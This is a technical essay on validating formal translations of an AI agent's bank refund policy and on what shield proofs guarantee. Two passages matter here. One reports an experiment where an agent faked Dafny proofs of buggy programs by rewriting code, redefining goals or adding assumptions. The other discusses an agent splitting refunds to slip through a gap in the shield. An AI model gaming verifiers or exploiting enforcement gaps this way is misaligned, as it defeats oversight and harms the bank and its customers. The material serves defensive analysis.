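*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studies how people misunderstand LTL. The project began after a speaker at a research talk made a mistake while introducing LTL, and an audience with some knowledge of it didn't notice.

In one study, students and researchers translated short English sentences, such as descriptions of a panel with three coloured lights, into linear temporal logic (LTL). Students who had taken classes on LTL got 47% of the formulas wrong in both 2021 and 2022, and researchers with some experience of LTL got 28% wrong. Translating formulas into English was easier, with error rates of 23% and 24% for the students and 15% for the researchers. A person reviewing a formula is therefore less likely to make a mistake than a person writing one, but mistakes are still quite likely.

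The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always" or, occasionally, adding it where it didn't belong, which happened in 64 of 398 answers. People confused strong and weak "until" in only two cases when writing formulas, but about half of the 2021 students did so when reading them. Many people misused "until" in other ways when writing, so the low count is not very reassuring.

One common wrong answer, G red U ¬red, is true whenever the light is off at the first step, because "until" then requires nothing of its left side. Greenman and colleagues mistakenly describe the formula as impossible to satisfy. If experts on these mistakes can make this error, a policy owner who reads formulas only occasionally will need help.

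In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later tested people on finite traces, the kind that agents produce. Attendees of a research symposium on the subject, along with a few people who may have been their colleagues, got 34% of the formulas wrong. Two classes of students got 21% and 25% wrong. But the students had just studied the material, and many of the symposium respondents had only 15 minutes, so the difference doesn't show that experts know less.

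Fourteen people made the same mistake with "Red is on exactly once". Their formula required the light to be on at some step and off at every later step, but put no limit on earlier steps. If the bank translated "refund each charge exactly once" this way, the formula would accept five refunds of one charge, because no refund follows the fifth.

### Errors language models make

The success rates that Newcomb and Ochoa report imply that about 114 of their 450 formulas were wrong. They counted these errors, with some formulas containing more than one:

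| Error | Count |
|---|---|
| Left out a phrase or other logic from the requirement | 32 |
| Formulated a proposition badly | 29 |
| Could be true when the requirement was violated | 23 |
| Left out a temporal operator | 18 |
| Defined propositions the formula didn't use | 12 |
| Wrote a proposition in the negative | 8 |
| Added an implication the requirement didn't contain | 7 |
| Misused an operator | 6 |
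| Used incorrect syntax | 2 |

The models seem to have had more trouble capturing the whole requirement than using the operators correctly, whereas people often made mistakes with the operators. But the tests differed too much for a fair comparison. The people translated short sentences about a few lights or the parts of a train, while the models worked from real software documents and had to invent their own propositions.

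The 23 formulas that could be true during a violation are permissive by definition. It is harder to tell from the counts whether the other errors are permissive or too strict. For example, omitting R2's approval requirement would be permissive, but omitting "above $500" would make the shield require approval for every refund.

Ma and colleagues use the term "silent failures" for formulas that are valid but mean the wrong thing. When they asked GPT-4o directly for formulas, nearly half of its errors were misunderstandings about time, and nearly half came from flattening nested conditions.

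One of their examples shows that the reference formulas can be questionable too. In it, a navigation system must average the angles from two modules "unless" it switches to a single module or regains its GPS signal. The reference formula uses strong "until", so a run in which neither exception ever occurred would violate it. In ordinary English, "unless" doesn't imply that the exception will happen, so weak "until" seems the better translation.

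## Testing whether the formula says what the policy says

A program can compare a formula only with another expression of what the bank meant, which may itself be wrong or incomplete. The table lists the usual methods, roughly in order of increasing effort.

| Method | What the formula is compared with |
|---|---|
| Syntax and schema checks | The language's grammar and the list of tools |
| Checks for contradiction, redundancy and triviality | The other formulas, assuming each rule should have some effect |
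| Coverage and faithfulness checks | The sentences of the policy |
| Labelled traces | The owner's verdicts on particular cases |
| Deliberate changes | Altered copies of itself, to see whether the labelled traces can tell them apart |
| Translation back into prose | The original wording, as a reader understands it |
| Independent translations | Another translator's reading |
| Trial run | Real sessions, as staff judge them |

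### Checks that don't need the owner

The syntax and schema checks described earlier cost almost nothing, so they should run on every draft.

A solver can check the formulas for contradictions, redundancy and triviality by searching for traces. The formulas contradict each other if no trace satisfies all of them. A formula is redundant if no trace violates it while satisfying all the others, and trivial if no trace violates it at all. Palumbo and colleagues point out that a policy author can also ask under what conditions the rules would block a sensitive action.

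Some conflicts between rules affect only a few cases. An, Bayless and colleagues, whose paper describes Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, translated Ryanair's refund policy. The policy first rules out refunds for passengers who didn't travel although their flight operated, and a later section makes exceptions, for instance for passengers who were denied boarding. The translation turned these into two separate rules, which conflict only for a passenger who was denied boarding and didn't travel. Many other situations satisfy both rules, so using a solver to find one wouldn't reveal the conflict. It appeared only when someone tested a question about denied boarding.

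### Coverage and faithfulness

Palumbo and colleagues use two checks for FORGE, their Datalog shield. Coverage means that each relevant requirement in the text has at least one formal rule representing it, so this check would fail if the translator forgot R3. Faithfulness means that the text justifies each formal rule, so this check would fail if the translator added a 30-minute limit to R2.

A formula that is too weak can pass both the coverage and justification checks. For a refund of a charge, R2 requires a supervisor's approval of that charge, but suppose its formula accepts approval of any charge. R2 has a formula, so coverage holds, and R2 justifies the formula, because approval of the refunded charge is also approval of some charge. Checking coverage phrase by phrase would help, since nothing in the formula corresponds to "of that charge".

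When FORGE enforced its translated policies, agents' average success on τ²-Bench rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% for retail tasks. This suggests the translations didn't block much legitimate work. It is weaker evidence that no rule was missing, because a missing rule wouldn't block any actions.

### Cases that the owner labels

A policy's owner may not be able to read a formula but can usually say whether the agent should have made a particular refund. In Anand and colleagues' system, a language model labels the test traces, but the owner's labels are better evidence of what the policy means because the owner has the authority to decide that.

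According to *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), AWS's service can suggest the cases by generating scenarios from the formal rules and asking the user whether each one could happen. AWS recommends doing this before writing any tests by hand. A solver generates the scenarios, so what the rules imply about each one is already known, and a disagreement with the user points to a faulty rule. A failed test in ordinary language is harder to interpret, because a language model has to translate the test first and may make a mistake. A bank can avoid this problem by writing its tests as traces of tool calls.

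*Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), which is about checking ordinary programs, describes proving that a specification agrees with a test suite. Its method still requires a user to review the results, and the proof can't cover cases missing from the suite.

An and colleagues tested a translation of the Ryanair policy on 62 cases, before and after people spent several hours correcting it. Correct approvals rose from 11 to 20 out of 44, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. The absence of wrong approvals is limited evidence, because only 18 cases called for the system to withhold approval. A system that wrongly approved 15% of such cases would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 18 right. The people making the corrections had access to about two-thirds of the test cases.

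Correcting the formula for one case can make it wrong on another, so the bank should rerun every labelled trace after each correction. Mazza and Levi's system guards against the same problem when a program gives wrong verdicts. The model that repairs the program also receives the examples it got right and is told not to change those verdicts.

### Changing the formula on purpose

A formula can pass every test because the tests are too easy. To find out, the bank can make small changes to the formula and see whether any test fails. Suppose the owner has labelled three traces for R2:

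- The supervisor approves charge 9, then the agent refunds $600 on it. Allow.
- The agent refunds $600 on charge 9 as its first action, without approval. Block.
- The agent refunds $400 on charge 9 without approval. Allow.

The correct formula, G (large-refund(c) → O approved(c)), passes all three. The table shows six altered versions.

| Change | Does a test fail? | Trace that would reveal the change |
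|---|---|---|
| Limit raised from $500 to $5,000 | Yes | |
| "Once in the past" becomes "eventually" | Yes | |
| The implication is reversed | Yes | |
| "Above $500" becomes "$500 or more" | **No** | An unapproved refund of exactly $500 |
| Approval of any charge is enough | **No** | The supervisor approves charge 8 and the agent refunds $600 on charge 9 |
| "Always" is missing | **No** | The agent reads a balance, then makes an unapproved $600 refund |

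The owner should label the three extra traces and add them to the tests. If the owner would block the unapproved $500 refund, either the original formula or the policy's wording was wrong.

*Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2026) compared 546 altered cloud access policies with their originals. Of the altered policies, 302 (55%) were more permissive than the original and 48 (9%) were less permissive. Another 44 (8%) allowed some new requests and blocked some that the original allowed, and 126 (23%) were equivalent to the original. The solver ran out of time on the rest. The comparison left out policies that allowed nothing, so it probably understates how often an alteration makes a policy less permissive. No test can distinguish an equivalent version from the original, so a solver should remove equivalent versions before anyone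 tries to find a test that does.

### Translating the formula back into prose

A policy owner can review a sentence more easily than a formula, but a fluent sentence may hide an error in the formula. A language model asked to explain the formula that accepts approval of any charge might write "Refunds above $500 need a supervisor's approval", which sounds like R2. A fixed template would produce the clumsier "Always, if the agent refunds more than $500 on charge c, then a supervisor has approved some charge", where the words "some charge" reveal the mistake. An and colleagues use templates so that a language model can't add or obscure anything.

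Vatsa and colleagues had language models explain 587 access policies and then rebuild each policy from the explanation alone. Among the reasoning models, explanations of the rebuilt policies were 91% to 96% similar to the original explanations, but 36% to 94% of the rebuilt policies were equivalent to the originals, depending on the model. Two policies can therefore differ even when their explanations are almost the same.

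Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, treat agreement between two formulas as evidence of a faithful translation. Their system translates a statement into a formula, the formula back into prose, and that prose into a second formula. A formal tool then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, the system looks for the step that went wrong and tries to repair it. They tested the system on Texas traffic and wildlife statutes.

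Translating a formula into prose and back into the same formula can be weak evidence that it matches the policy. If the first formula omits "of that charge", an accurate description of it will refer to "some charge", and an accurate translation of that description will reproduce the error. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) makes the same criticism of round trips. Somebody still has to compare the prose description with the policy.

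PolicySummarizer, a tool by Vatsa and colleagues, describes what a whole policy allows. It converts the policy into an automaton and derives an exact pattern for the resources it permits. In one case, a language model reduced a pattern of over 4,000 characters to two short alternatives. The tool then measures how much the short version overlaps with the exact pattern, and shows the exact pattern if the overlap is too small.

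In one study, 41 students and software engineers did the same tasks twice, first by reading the raw policies and then with PolicySummarizer. In the hardest sub-task, they had to list what an edited policy no longer allowed. The correct answer was "nothing", because the old and new policies were equivalent. Accuracy on this sub-task rose from 39% with the raw policies to 93% with PolicySummarizer. Vatsa and colleagues note that a simple equivalence check would have given the answer.

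Some of the improvement may also come from seeing the task twice. Vatsa and colleagues estimate that repetition alone could have raised the number of correct answers from 16 to about 28 of the 41, compared with the 38 they observed. So the tool probably helps people see what a policy allows, but by less than the full rise from 16 to 38.

### Two translations of R2

Hall and Eiers used a solver to compare repeated translations and find ambiguous requirements. The same technique can test a formula that seems finished. Suppose two translators produce different formulas for R2:

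- A: G (large-refund(c) → O approved(c))
- B: G (large-total(c) → O approved(c))

Here large-refund(c) is true when a single refund on charge c exceeds $500, and large-total(c) is true when a refund brings the total refunded on charge c above $500.

The solver searches for a trace that satisfies A and violates B, starting with the shortest.

1. With one step, there is no such trace. The first refund on a charge is also the total, so the formulas agree.
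2. With two steps, the solver finds one. The agent refunds $500 on charge 9 and then another $1 on it, without approval. Neither refund exceeds $500, so A accepts the trace. The total is $501, so B rejects it.
3. In the other direction, the solver finds nothing at any length. A single refund above $500 always brings the total above $500, so every trace that satisfies B also satisfies A.

B is therefore strictly tighter than A. Solvers tend to return odd values, so the translator changes the refunds to $300 each, confirms that the formulas still disagree, and asks the owner:

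> A customer receives two refunds of $300 on the same charge, and no supervisor has approved either. Should the agent be allowed to make the second one?

If the owner says no, the bank adopts B and adds the trace to its tests with the label "block". It should also reword R2, since employees reading "refunds above $500" could make the same mistake as the first translator. If the owner instead says the answer depends on whether the refunds were for the same complaint, both formulas are wrong.

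### Same verdict, different meaning

A and B are both satisfiable, so checking only for satisfiability would not distinguish them. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) studies wrong translations that get the same verdict as a correct reference. In its simplest example, the wrong translation reverses a "greater than" sign, and the solver reports that both versions are satisfiable.

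Several detection methods were scored by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct translation above a randomly chosen incorrect one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The solver's verdict alone | 0.500 |
| Translation back into prose | 0.578 |
| A vote among five translations | 0.863 |
| A language model trained to spot wrong translations | 0.961 |

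The 0.500 follows from the verdicts being identical by design. The figure for translation into prose comes from a smaller set of examples, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others.

The trained model learned from labels that a solver produced by comparing translations with references. Once trained, it needs no reference, so a bank without one can use it. But the labels count a translation as correct if it is equivalent to the reference, and a reference can itself be a wrong translation. On a set of disputed cases, the trained model scored 0.907 at predicting equivalence to the reference but only 0.679 at predicting how a panel of language models interpreted the text. An ordinary model acting as judge scored 0.778 at predicting the panel's interpretation. The trained model also dropped to 0.642 on one unfamiliar style of logic problem, so a bank would need to test it on the bank's own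 rules first.

### What Amazon's "99%" measures

Automated Reasoning checks tests whether a chatbot's answer follows from a company's written policy. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) still claims "up to 99% accuracy". Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, reported that the system "exceeds 99% soundness". An and colleagues' paper, a later version with the same title, defines the term:

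soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals ÷ all decisions)

The system judged 563 answers three times each, making 1,689 decisions.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Decisions that were not wrong approvals | 99.4% |
| Precision | Approvals that were right | 94.4% (169 of 179) |
| Recall | Correct answers that the system approved | 14.9% (169 of 1,131) |
| Accuracy | Decisions that were right | 42.4% |

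A system that never approved anything would have 100% soundness. An and colleagues acknowledge this and also report recall. They argue that a company with thousands of chats a day mainly wants to know how often a customer will get a wrongly approved answer, and that it can revise the unapproved answers or pass them to staff. That is a fair argument for a chatbot in a regulated business. But if AWS's announcements are based on this soundness measurement, "accuracy at detecting correct responses" is a misleading name for it, because most readers would expect that phrase to mean something like recall.

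The 99.4% also doesn't show that the system translated the policies well. Nobody had corrected the translated policies used in this test, and the score was high in large part because the system rarely approved anything. A shield with the same figures would block about 85% of the calls the bank wanted to allow.

### When translators share a mistake

Automated Reasoning checks has three language models translate each answer and approves the answer only if all three translations agree. One model alone wrongly approved 27 of the 558 answers that deserved no approval, or 4.8%. Requiring agreement reduced that to 10. If the three models each made such errors independently at that rate, they would all wrongly approve the same answer about once in 9,000, so almost no wrong approvals should have remained.

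Some of the shared errors probably come from the formal policy. All three models translate the answer into its vocabulary, so if the policy is wrong, even perfect translations will lead to the same wrong result. The models may also share errors because they were trained on similar data. If "refund" usually means a payment to a customer, several models may overlook the page of the bank's manual that extends the term to fee reversals.

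*NeuroSTAR* (2026) has several generators write LTLf formulas, compares the formulas as automata, and feeds the differences back until the generators converge. It scored 96.4% and 100% on two strictly filtered test sets. The filtering removed 48% of the original benchmark data because of ambiguities and inconsistencies, so unfiltered policies would probably be harder. On driving laws, the main obstacle was missing atomic propositions.

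Clark and Katz check a language model's formula against a grammar of English that linguists wrote by hand, rather than against other models' translations. Their system, FOL-Proof, uses the grammar to derive the possible logical readings of a sentence, and a solver compares the model's formula with each. If one is equivalent, FOL-Proof certifies the formula. If none is, it rejects the formula only when it has searched every reading, and otherwise abstains. Clark and Katz report near-perfect accuracy on the formulas it certifies or rejects. When they showed the language model the grammar's closest reading after a rejection, it repaired 62.6% of its faulty formulas, compared with 4.8% without feedback.

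The grammar can't determine which reading the bank meant. "A supervisor must approve every refund" could mean that one particular supervisor approves them all, or that each refund needs some supervisor's approval. FOL-Proof would certify either reading. Clark and Katz cite audits in which up to 48% of sentences had more than one legitimate reading. Their logic lacks arithmetic and temporal operators, so it would need to be extended before it could check R2.

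A bank can make two translations more independent by giving the translators different sources. One person could translate the manual while another, without seeing it, writes rules from supervisors' past decisions. Where the two sets of rules differ, either a translation is wrong or the staff have not been following the policy.

### A trial run without blocking

In a trial run, the shield checks every call and records which ones it would block, but lets them all proceed. Staff can then review those calls to find restrictive errors before customers do.

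Permissive errors are among the calls the formula would have allowed, and there are too many of those to read. If one allowed refund in 1,000 lacks the right approval, a random sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including such a refund. A better method is to check all large refunds against the approvals database, using a query that someone wrote without looking at the formula.

The trial also can't show how the agent would respond to a refusal, because the agent never receives one. Because the trial blocks nothing, the bank needs to keep its existing controls in place or run the trial on recorded sessions. Rare events, such as a transfer from a frozen account, may not happen during the trial, so the bank still needs artificial traces for them.

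### Who signs off, and when to test again

The policy's owner should approve the labelled traces, the prose version of each rule and the list of rules the shield won't enforce. Asking the owner to approve the formulas adds little, since even the researchers in Greenman and colleagues' study misread 15% of the formulas they were shown. The engineer responsible for the tools should confirm that each proposition matches real events. Someone who didn't write the translation should try to find a trace that violates the policy but satisfies the formulas.

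AWS's service saves tests so that users can rerun them when a policy changes. Other changes call for new tests as well.

| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| The owner rewords a rule | Have a solver list what the new formula newly allows or blocks, and ask the owner about examples of each |
| A developer adds a tool | Check which rules should govern it, and write new traces that use it |
| A tool returns different fields or units | Run the tests against the live tool, because stored results won't show the change |
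| The agent gets a new model | Repeat the trial run, since the new model may make calls that the old one never tried |
| A new model judges free text | Measure its error rate again on labelled messages |
| The shield's software changes | Rerun all the saved traces |

New tools are the easiest change to miss. If a developer adds a tool called `reverse_fee`, every saved test will still pass, because none of them calls it.

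If a test fails after the policy is reworded, its label may be out of date. For example, if R2's limit rises to $800, the label on the trace with an unapproved $600 refund should change from "block" to "allow". Only the owner should make that change, because an engineer under pressure to release an update could otherwise make any failing test pass by editing its label.

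## What a proof is worth if the translation may be wrong

Suppose the bank has tested its formulas, and an engineer has proved that the shield enforces them. The bank still can't promise that its agent will never break the policy, because the policy is written in prose and the proof covers only the formulas, which may not translate it correctly.

### What the proof covers

Let φ be the formal specification, limited to rules that a shield can enforce by blocking, and let T be the set of traces the agent can produce while the shield is running. The proof establishes

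T ⊆ Sat(φ)

where Sat(φ) is the set of traces that satisfy φ, and ⊆ means "is contained in". Palumbo and colleagues attach two conditions to this result for their shield, FORGE. The shield must intercept every relevant action before it takes effect, and the facts it receives must accurately describe what happened. The result needs no assumption about the model, so it holds even if the agent has misunderstood its task or is following an attacker's instructions.

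The bank wants T ⊆ Π, where Π is the intended policy. This follows if

Sat(φ) ⊆ Π

The formula has to imply the policy, which means that the policy's authors would accept every trace that satisfies the formula. R6 has no formula, so the bank policy as a whole fails this test, and the bank has to apply the test one rule at a time. The table applies it to three faulty versions of R2, assuming that the owner set no time limit on approvals.

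| Formula for R2 | Does it imply R2? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds above $500 need approval of that charge within the last hour | Yes | No refund breaks R2, but some customers wait for a second approval |
| Refunds above $500 need approval of any charge | No | Approval of charge 8 unlocks a $600 refund on charge 9 |
| Refunds above $600 need approval of that charge within the last hour | No | A $550 refund needs no approval |

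A translation error therefore preserves safety if and only if it is purely restrictive. A constraint that is too loose about the amount is unsafe even if it is also too strict about time.

An agent might stay within the policy even when the formula fails the test, because it never takes an action that the formula allows and the policy forbids. But then the bank is relying on the model's good behaviour, which the shield was supposed to make unnecessary.

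Nobody can prove that the formula implies the policy, because the policy has no formal version to compare it with. If someone wrote one, they would still have to ask whether that version matched the original policy.

### The sceptical argument

A sceptic could argue as follows:

1. The proof concerns the formula.
2. Nobody has proved that the formula captures the policy.
3. Safety means complying with the policy.
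4. Therefore, the bank has proved nothing about safety.

Premises 1 and 2 are true, but premise 3 is doubtful. Paying out money from an account without an identity check is dangerous regardless of what R1 was meant to say, so a proof that the agent can't do this is a proof about safety, though a narrow one.

Even if we grant premise 3, the conclusion doesn't follow. The premises show only that the bank hasn't proved its agent safe, not that it has proved nothing about safety. The bank has proved a conditional: if the formula implies R1, no trace that the shield permits will break R1. The bank therefore has to worry about one line of logic, the records behind it and the routes around the shield, rather than what the model might do in every possible conversation. By the sceptic's reasoning, a structural engineer's calculations would also prove nothing about a bridge, since they assume a maximum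 load that nobody can prove.

The sceptic can still argue that mistakes are more likely in writing the formula than in enforcing it. If so, a proof that the formula is enforced removes only the smaller source of doubt.

### Where verified software went wrong

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found 16 bugs across three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, whose developers had written machine-checked proofs. Such systems keep copies of data on several servers, and the protocols that keep the copies consistent are notoriously hard to program.

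| Location | Bugs | Example | Counterpart in a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code linking the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in pieces | Code that intercepts calls and sets propositions |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed | The policy compiler and solver |
| Specification | 2 | Nothing required the server to carry out each request only once | The formulas |
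| Verified protocols | 0 | | The evaluation of the formulas |

The researchers demonstrated the gap in IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines of code so that the program no longer discarded duplicate requests. The altered program still passed verification. In a payment system, that change could mean paying the same bill twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that "linearizability", the property they had proved, didn't require discarding duplicates as they understood the term. Specialists can therefore disagree about what even a technical term requires.

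The other specification bug was an assertion that repeated the condition of the "if" statement around it, so it was always true. The bank's stolen-card formula was similarly vacuous because its condition could never hold.

The researchers spent more than eight months on the study and specifically looked for protocol bugs, which are common in unverified systems. They found none, which suggests that the proofs prevented them. But every bug they found was in something the proofs assumed to be correct. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, posted to a mailing list about system safety, Jones (2017) objected that the fair comparison is with systems checked by other techniques on the same budget. The study can't show whether proof was the best use of the developers' time.

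Three research prototypes are also a small sample. For an agent's policy, specification bugs probably make up more than two in 16 of the total, because computer scientists have spent decades defining consistency precisely and nobody has done that for R2. Neither specification bug made a server crash or return a wrong answer at the time, so ordinary use wouldn't have revealed them.

### How far one wrong rule spreads

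Suppose the bank's full manual yields 40 prohibitions, each with a 95% chance of being right, and that errors in different rules are independent. The chance that all 40 are right is

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13

so a claim that the agent can't break any of them is probably false. But the shield joins the rules with "and", which means that every permitted trace satisfies each formula separately. If rule 12 has the wrong limit, rule 7 still holds. On average two rules would be wrong, and there is a 95% chance that at least 36 are right. Some of the wrong ones will be restrictive and leave no gap at all.

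Prohibitions fail one at a time like this only if they share no parts. In FORGE, many rules can share one definition of tainted data. If the translator omits the line that passes taint from a document to whatever the agent derives from it, all of those rules become weaker.

Permits are riskier because a call needs to match only one of them. With ten permits P and 40 prohibitions F, the shield allows a call only if

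(P₁ ∨ … ∨ P₁₀) ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ … ∨ F₄₀)

If each permit has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. If a permit is too broad, the prohibitions still hold, but they cover only dangers that somebody thought of. Suppose the policy lets staff test any tool, and the translator omits the condition that the user be on staff. The agent could then close accounts or change customers' addresses unless a prohibition covered those actions.

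An exception inside one prohibition weakens only that prohibition, but a general exception can weaken every rule it covers. If the manual suspends all 40 rules "in an emergency", and the labelling function treats any message containing the word "urgent" as an emergency, that one mistake disables all 40. General exceptions, permits and shared definitions therefore deserve more of the reviewers' time than ordinary prohibitions.

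### One channel that might be perfect

How much protection does a rule provide if it has a 5% chance of being wrong? Nuclear engineers faced a similar question in the early 1990s, when they assessed the shutdown system of the Sizewell B reactor in England. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) explains that the reactor has two protection systems, either of which can shut it down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults, so it was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might contain no design faults.

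Littlewood and Rushby call a channel "perfect" if it will never fail. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel B is not perfect.

1. The system fails only if A fails and B is imperfect, since it is safe whenever A works or B is perfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A does.
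3. Whether B contains a fault is a fixed fact about its design. Learning that it does tells us nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand, so the two probabilities can be multiplied.

This gives

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

Multiplying the failure probabilities would be wrong for two ordinary channels, because some demands are harder than others and both channels tend to fail on the hard ones. If each fails once in 1,000 demands, they will generally fail together more often than once in a million.

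For R2, channel A is the agent's own compliance and channel B is the shield. An unapproved refund goes through only if the agent attempts one and the shield has a gap. If the agent attempts one in 1 session in 100, and there is a 5% chance that the rule is wrong, the bound is

0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005

or 5 sessions in 10,000. The 5% has to cover every way the shield could fail, so this assumes that interception and grounding are sound.

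The figure of five bad sessions is an average that reflects the bank's uncertainty about whether the rule is right. If the rule is right, 10,000 sessions will contain none, and if it is wrong, they may contain 100, so the bank shouldn't expect to see five.

A proof lowers p_B but can't make it zero. Littlewood and Rushby consider replacing "perfect" with "has a valid proof of correctness" but reject the change because the specification behind the proof may be flawed.

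The method also needs a channel B that could be perfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, limit the product to channels simple enough for perfection to be possible. R5 fails this test because its shield would rely on a classifier, which is certain to make some mistakes, so p_B is 1 and the bound is no better than the agent's own rate of 1 in 100. The classifier may still catch most violations, but the bank has to measure how many. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives a related reason to keep machine learning out of such guards: they need more assurance than the component they protect, and learning may make their behaviour unverifiable.

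### When the two channels share a mistake

Step 3 treats p_A and p_B as known. In practice the bank has to estimate them, and its uncertainty about one may be related to its uncertainty about the other.

Suppose the same language model translates R2 and runs the agent. If it overlooks the words "of that charge" when translating, it will probably overlook them when issuing refunds too. Suppose also that an agent that misreads R2 this way breaks it in 10% of sessions, while the average across correct and incorrect readings is still 1 in 100. The probability of a bad session is then 0.05 × 0.10, or 50 in 10,000, which is ten times the earlier bound.

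The bank can repair the calculation by measuring how often this particular agent breaks R2, because step 3 holds again once p_A is known. To measure this, people have to judge the agent's sessions against the written policy, because the shield's log records no violation when the agent uses a gap in the formula.

Other shared faults are harder to measure. Littlewood and Rushby allow for them by adding a term C, the probability of a fault that defeats both channels at once:

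P(system fails) ≤ C + p_A × p_B

In their example, C is 1 in 100,000, p_A is 1 in 1,000 and p_B is 1 in 100. The result is about 2 in 100,000, and half of it comes from C. For the bank, a C of 1 in 1,000 would raise the bound from 5 to 15 in 10,000, and improving the formula further would then achieve little.

They also cite a result that holds however the doubts about p_A and p_B are related. If the bank is 90% confident that p_A is below 1% and 90% confident that p_B is below 5%, it can be at least 80% confident that the chance of failure is below 0.05%, because the chance that at least one of the two bounds is wrong is at most 20%.

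An incident on an Airbus A340 in 2005 illustrates a shared fault. Two engines stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the one judged healthier was in charge, but a failure kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored fuel levels, but the aircraft discarded its warnings unless both computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both the choice of computer and the discarded warnings to one mistaken idea in the requirements about how to judge a computer's health.

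They conclude that a monitor should check properties close to what people care about, such as the fuel in each tank, instead of each component's detailed requirements. For R2, the bank could compare the money leaving its refund account with the approvals database. That check would catch an unapproved refund whichever tool the agent used.

### When the agent searches for gaps

Suppose R2's formula has the gap for split refunds. The shield blocks an unapproved $600 refund, so the agent makes two refunds of $300. This alone doesn't break the bound, because the session already counted towards p_A when the agent attempted the first refund, and step 2 assumed that a faulty shield would let it through.

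The bound does fail if the gap attracts more attempts. A customer who gets money this way may tell others, and further training that rewards completed refunds could teach the agent to split them from the start. The bank's earlier measurement of 1 in 100 would then be out of date. If somebody tries to exploit a gap in every session, p_A is close to 1 and the bound rises to p_B, which is 5%, or 500 in 10,000. The agent's good record in ordinary sessions gives no protection against such a determined search, so protection depends entirely on the quality of the formula.

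Searching for a translation that passes the verifier can also undermine the proof. *Neuro-Formal Verification* reports an experiment with 103 correct Python programs and 103 buggy ones. An agent translated each program and its specification into Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and could revise its work until it passed. The agent "proved" 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the buggy ones. In 57% of the false proofs it had rewritten the program, in 35% it had restated the goal using functions of its own, and in the remaining 8% it had assumed something the proof needed.

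The remedy was to make the model translate each program before it saw the goal, then freeze the translation. With GPT-5.6 Sol, false proofs fell to 5 of the 103 buggy programs, but the system proved only 72 of the correct programs. GPT-5 mini still produced 38 false proofs under the same procedure.

In one of the five remaining cases, a program was supposed to return the largest number in a list but returned that number plus one. The model defined "largest" by copying the program's loop, including the error, so the program met the specification. A bank would risk the same failure if it let a model infer the meaning of R2 from the refund tool's code.

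### The dispute over guarantees

Much of the wider argument about formal guarantees is about whether anyone can write the specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Such a system has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects the outside world; a safety specification, which describes which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that people can audit.

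The bank's shield guarantees less, but it needs no world model because its formulas concern tool calls and records, not effects on the world. R1's formula ensures that a caller passed an identity check, but the caller may have used a stolen passcode or had a fraudster standing beside them. To show that customers don't lose money to fraud, the bank would need a model of how fraudsters behave.

A later post, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, defends the programme against critics including Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave a talk called "Formal Verification is Overrated". The post argues that the approach suits AI systems that people can't safely deal with directly because the systems might be able to exploit human psychology. In the comments, one critic asks how anybody could write a specification that rules out such exploitation. Another comment dismisses as "risible"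 the idea that people will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. It also calls monitoring a system while it runs an excellent idea, but one that would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. A reply concedes that much of the programme is at an early stage but defends the part that would make ordinary software more secure.

The critics seem right about psychology but too sweeping about everything else. Like R6, "Don't exploit the customer's psychology" doesn't specify an action that a program could recognise. R1 does, and preventing an agent from moving money without an identity check is a worthwhile gain.

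The remark about monitoring assumes that a guarantee has to be unconditional. If the guarantee depends on the formula being right, the bank has good reason to monitor for sessions that satisfy the formula but still look wrong to the owner. But the critics' objection to the name is fair, because few people who hear "guaranteed safe" will think of the conditions.

Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue more narrowly for symbolic checks on the output of neural networks when the constraints are hard and specifiable, checking takes little computation compared with solving, and violations have serious consequences. R1 meets all three conditions. However, most of their evidence comes from Sudoku, which is a good test of checking but doesn't test translation, because the rules define the game and the specification therefore can't differ from what anyone intended.

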